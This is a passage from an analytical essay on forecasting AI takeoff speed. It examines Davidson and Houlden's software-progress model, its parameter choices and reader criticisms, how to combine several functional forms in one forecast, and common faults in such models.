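| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r_cog | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A fourth quantity, (1−γ)λ, determines how quickly the pace changes, and they draw its value from the range 0.15 to 0.6. They then calculate how many years of AI progress, at the recent combined pace of software and compute, would happen in one year. The result is at least three years in about 60% of draws and at least ten years in about 20%. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

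They also try two variants. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the results. Letting AI speed up research gradually before full automation nearly doubles the chance of the most dramatic outcome, ten years of progress in one, from 17% to 32%. They attribute this increase to the more favourable parameter values they use in that variant, and they still consider their main conclusion unchanged.

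### Compute bottlenecks as an adjustment to r

The estimate of r_cog starts from data on image classifiers and passes through five adjustments:

| Step | r_cog afterwards |
|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency compared with growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms also make AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
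| Researchers lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Only the starting value is estimated directly from data. Davidson and Houlden then set the range from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, which by itself gives a 58% chance that r_cog exceeds 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of the returns to software research, with central values between 0.8 and 4, and the range looks reasonable beside them. But the range depends heavily on the adjustments. If losing compute growth had halved r_cog instead of cutting it by a quarter, the median would be about 0.8 and the chance of initial acceleration 39%.

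Treating compute bottlenecks this way lowers r_cog by the same proportion no matter how much AI labour there is. In a CES function with ρ below 0, the reduction would grow as labour grew. Davidson and Houlden call their choice of σ = 1 an important assumption. In Forethought's earlier note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson had described the equivalent choice, ρ = 0, as "likely a bit too high".

Suppose ρ is −0.2 (the low end of the range Davidson thinks most likely), compute and labour have equal weights today, and λ and β keep their median values. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed make labour 900 times as large. At that point 1% more labour raises research effort by 0.2%, compared with 0.5% under Cobb-Douglas, so r_cog starts at about 0.5 instead of 1.2. It falls to about 0.15 by the time software has improved a thousandfold. Starting from the same eightfold speed-up, the first year brings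 about 1.6 years' worth of AI progress, compared with more than three under Cobb-Douglas with the median parameters.

Some of the published draws also give results this low, because they combine a small initial speed-up with a low r_cog. But r_cog doesn't fall this fast in any of them, so the simulation gives results this low too little probability if compute and labour are complements.

### What readers objected to

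In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one reader argued that 40 pages of economics and simulation gave a false impression of rigour because the inputs were so crude. For instance, they estimate that fundamental improvements could make the brain's learning algorithm 3 to 30 times more efficient. The reader asked why the upper figure was not 300 or three million, and worried that casual readers would greatly overestimate the evidence behind the headline.

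Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. He argued that without the simulation he would understand less well what his own guesses imply, and other people could not substitute theirs. He conceded that the uncertainty about the limits of software is much wider than the range he had sampled, and he removed the word "exactly" from his description of what the paper forecasts.

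Another reader thought the top of that range was too low, so Davidson reran the simulation with the upper limit on gains beyond human learning raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. The forecast of at least three years of progress in one therefore depends little on the guessed limit, while the probabilities of extreme outcomes depend mostly on it.

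Davidson is right that an explicit model is easier to criticise than a hunch, but his model's shortness doesn't justify its form, because a short model can rest on as many assumptions as a long one. One reader objected to the form, as Tadepalli does with similar models, because it counts a smarter AI as a larger number of copies. Davidson replied that the model also assumes extra copies never stop being useful, and that he hopes these two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel.

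### Ways to report several forms

A forecaster can run the model once for each functional form and publish the results side by side. The forecaster then doesn't have to assign probabilities to the forms, and readers can see which assumption each forecast depends on. But readers usually want one number, and they may pick whichever result looks central.

Draper gives the example of a 1980 oil price forecast by a group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford, who used ten econometric models under 12 scenarios. They concentrated on a "reference" scenario in their report but warned readers not to treat it as the forecast. For 1986, that scenario implied a price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of $27 to $51 across the models. The actual price was about $13, and one of the other 11 scenarios was close to what happened. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested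 $500 billion based on forecasts like this one.

A forecaster can instead average over forms by giving each one a probability and combining the results. Draper did this for the oil scenarios and got a 90% range of $20 to $92. The actual price still fell outside that range, but anyone relying on it would have hedged more. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024), which treats the oil example as 120 separate models, warns that poor structural choices can produce unrealistically narrow intervals.

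Draper also splits the uncertainty into two parts:

total variance = average variance within forms + variance between the forms' means

In the matched-forms example, a million-fold gain took 2.0, 3.0 or 4.1 years depending on the equation. If parameter uncertainty adds a standard deviation of half a year to each of these times and the equations get equal weight, the overall standard deviation is about one year, and the choice of equation accounts for about three-quarters of the variance. Using only one equation would therefore understate the standard deviation by half.

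It is difficult to choose how much weight each functional form should get in a combined forecast. Bayesian model averaging sets the weights by how well each form accounts for the data. Bowman (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, warns that these weights can depend on arbitrary choices about the parameters' prior distributions. With enough data, they also converge on the single model closest to the truth, even if that model is wrong. In takeoff modelling, by contrast, the record is short and rival forms fit it about equally well, so the weights stay close to the forecaster's initial guesses.

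Giving every published model equal weight is not neutral either, because so many models use Jones's law that it gets most of the weight. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) notes that uncertainty in the weights and covariance between models can cancel the benefits of averaging. *Informing policy via dynamic models* (2023), a study of cholera forecasts for Haiti, adds that a weighted average can be problematic when the models' forecasts are very different. If one form predicts an explosion and another a plateau, their average may describe a future that is unlikely under both.

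Some functional forms are special cases of a larger family, so a forecaster can sample the parameter that distinguishes them. For example, drawing ρ from a range that includes 0 covers Cobb-Douglas as well as functions with a ceiling. Draper calls this continuous model expansion and often prefers it to a list of separate forms. The AI Futures Model uses it for several of its switches.

However, the range chosen for ρ determines how much weight each functional form gets, often without anyone noticing. If a forecaster draws ρ uniformly between −0.4 and 0.1, 80% of the draws are negative and so put a ceiling on research effort. Other parameters may also change meaning with the form, so a value estimated under Cobb-Douglas may be wrong for a CES function. And some forms don't belong to a common family. For example, no value of ρ adds a three-month training run to the feedback loop.

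A forecaster can combine these methods by widening the parameter ranges where one family covers several forms, listing the remaining forms separately, and publishing the weight and result for each form. Draper considers these weights and results the minimum that readers need to judge the combined figure. Suppose the chance of making three years' progress in one year is 60% under Cobb-Douglas and 10% under strong complements. Equal weights give a combined chance of 35%, and a reader who puts 80% on strong complements can recalculate it as 20%.

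If effort is limited, Draper would add forms that are plausible given the data and produce substantially different forecasts. A form with training delays would therefore be more useful than a second CES function with a slightly different ρ. No method accounts for a form that nobody has thought of. Draper considers setting aside some probability for "other", but concludes that nobody can say how much or where to put it.

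### A mixture of three forms

Take the power law, the capped form and the A log A form from the matched example, which all start with a growth rate of 100% a year, and give each a one-in-three chance. The level of A, starting from 1, is then:

| | After 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 4.0 | 16 | infinite | infinite |
| Capped form | 3.9 | 14 | 131 | about 1 million |
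| A log A | 3.7 | 9 | 31 | about 1,060 |
| Median | 3.9 | 14 | 131 | about 1 million |
| Mean | 3.9 | 13 | infinite | infinite |

The mean is infinite from the second year because the power law, which has a third of the weight, is infinite from then on. Lowering its weight to 1% would not help. Drawing the parameters from a range makes the problem start earlier. If the slope of the power law is drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, 8% of its draws reach infinity within 18 months, and the mean becomes infinite as soon as the first one does.

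The median stays finite as long as singular outcomes have less than half the weight, because it depends only on the order of the outcomes. Changing the largest value from a thousand to infinity doesn't affect it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which derives a probability distribution for the date of an explosion, notes that Chan and colleagues read infinity as the point where their equation breaks down. The median still works under that reading, because it only requires such an outcome to be larger than the others.

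Adding a ceiling, as Davidson and Houlden do, makes the mean finite but not informative, because the mean is then about a third of the ceiling, the number forecasters know least about. If the power law stops at a million-fold gain, the mean after two years is about 330,000. If it stops at 10^11, the mean is about 33 billion. The median is 131 in both cases.

If one functional form levels off before a milestone, it never reaches that milestone, so the mean forecast date across forms is infinite. The median date is finite if the forms that reach the milestone have more than half the weight.

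The median in the table is just the value from the capped form, so reporting it alone would not show that the other forms predict 31 and infinity after two years. Forecasters should therefore also report the probability of passing particular levels. Here the chance of a thousandfold gain within two years is one in three, which is the weight on the power law.

### Common faults

A forecaster can make a weak assumption easy to find by saying so. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, for instance, states that nobody can yet measure what is probably its most important unknown, and that history offers no analogue. When a forecast comes without such a statement, these signs can help:

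| Fault | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The form determines the date | The date barely moves when inputs change | The *AI 2027* timelines model gave 2035 even with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds |
| A parameter has no data behind it | The chance of extreme outcomes follows the range the modeller chose | The limits of software in Davidson and Houlden |
| The form contains a threshold | The result flips when σ crosses 1 | Fixed chips and raw compute in Whitfill and Wu |
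| All draws use one form | Thousands of runs differ in speed but none has a ceiling on research effort | Any simulation that fixes σ at 1 |
| The forecaster averages over singular runs | The mean changes enormously when the ceiling does | The mixture of three forms |
| The forecaster reuses a value fitted to another form | The date jumps when the form changes and moves back after refitting | Kokotajlo's switch to an exponential time horizon |
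| Models share equations | They agree on a date but use the same law of motion | Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model |
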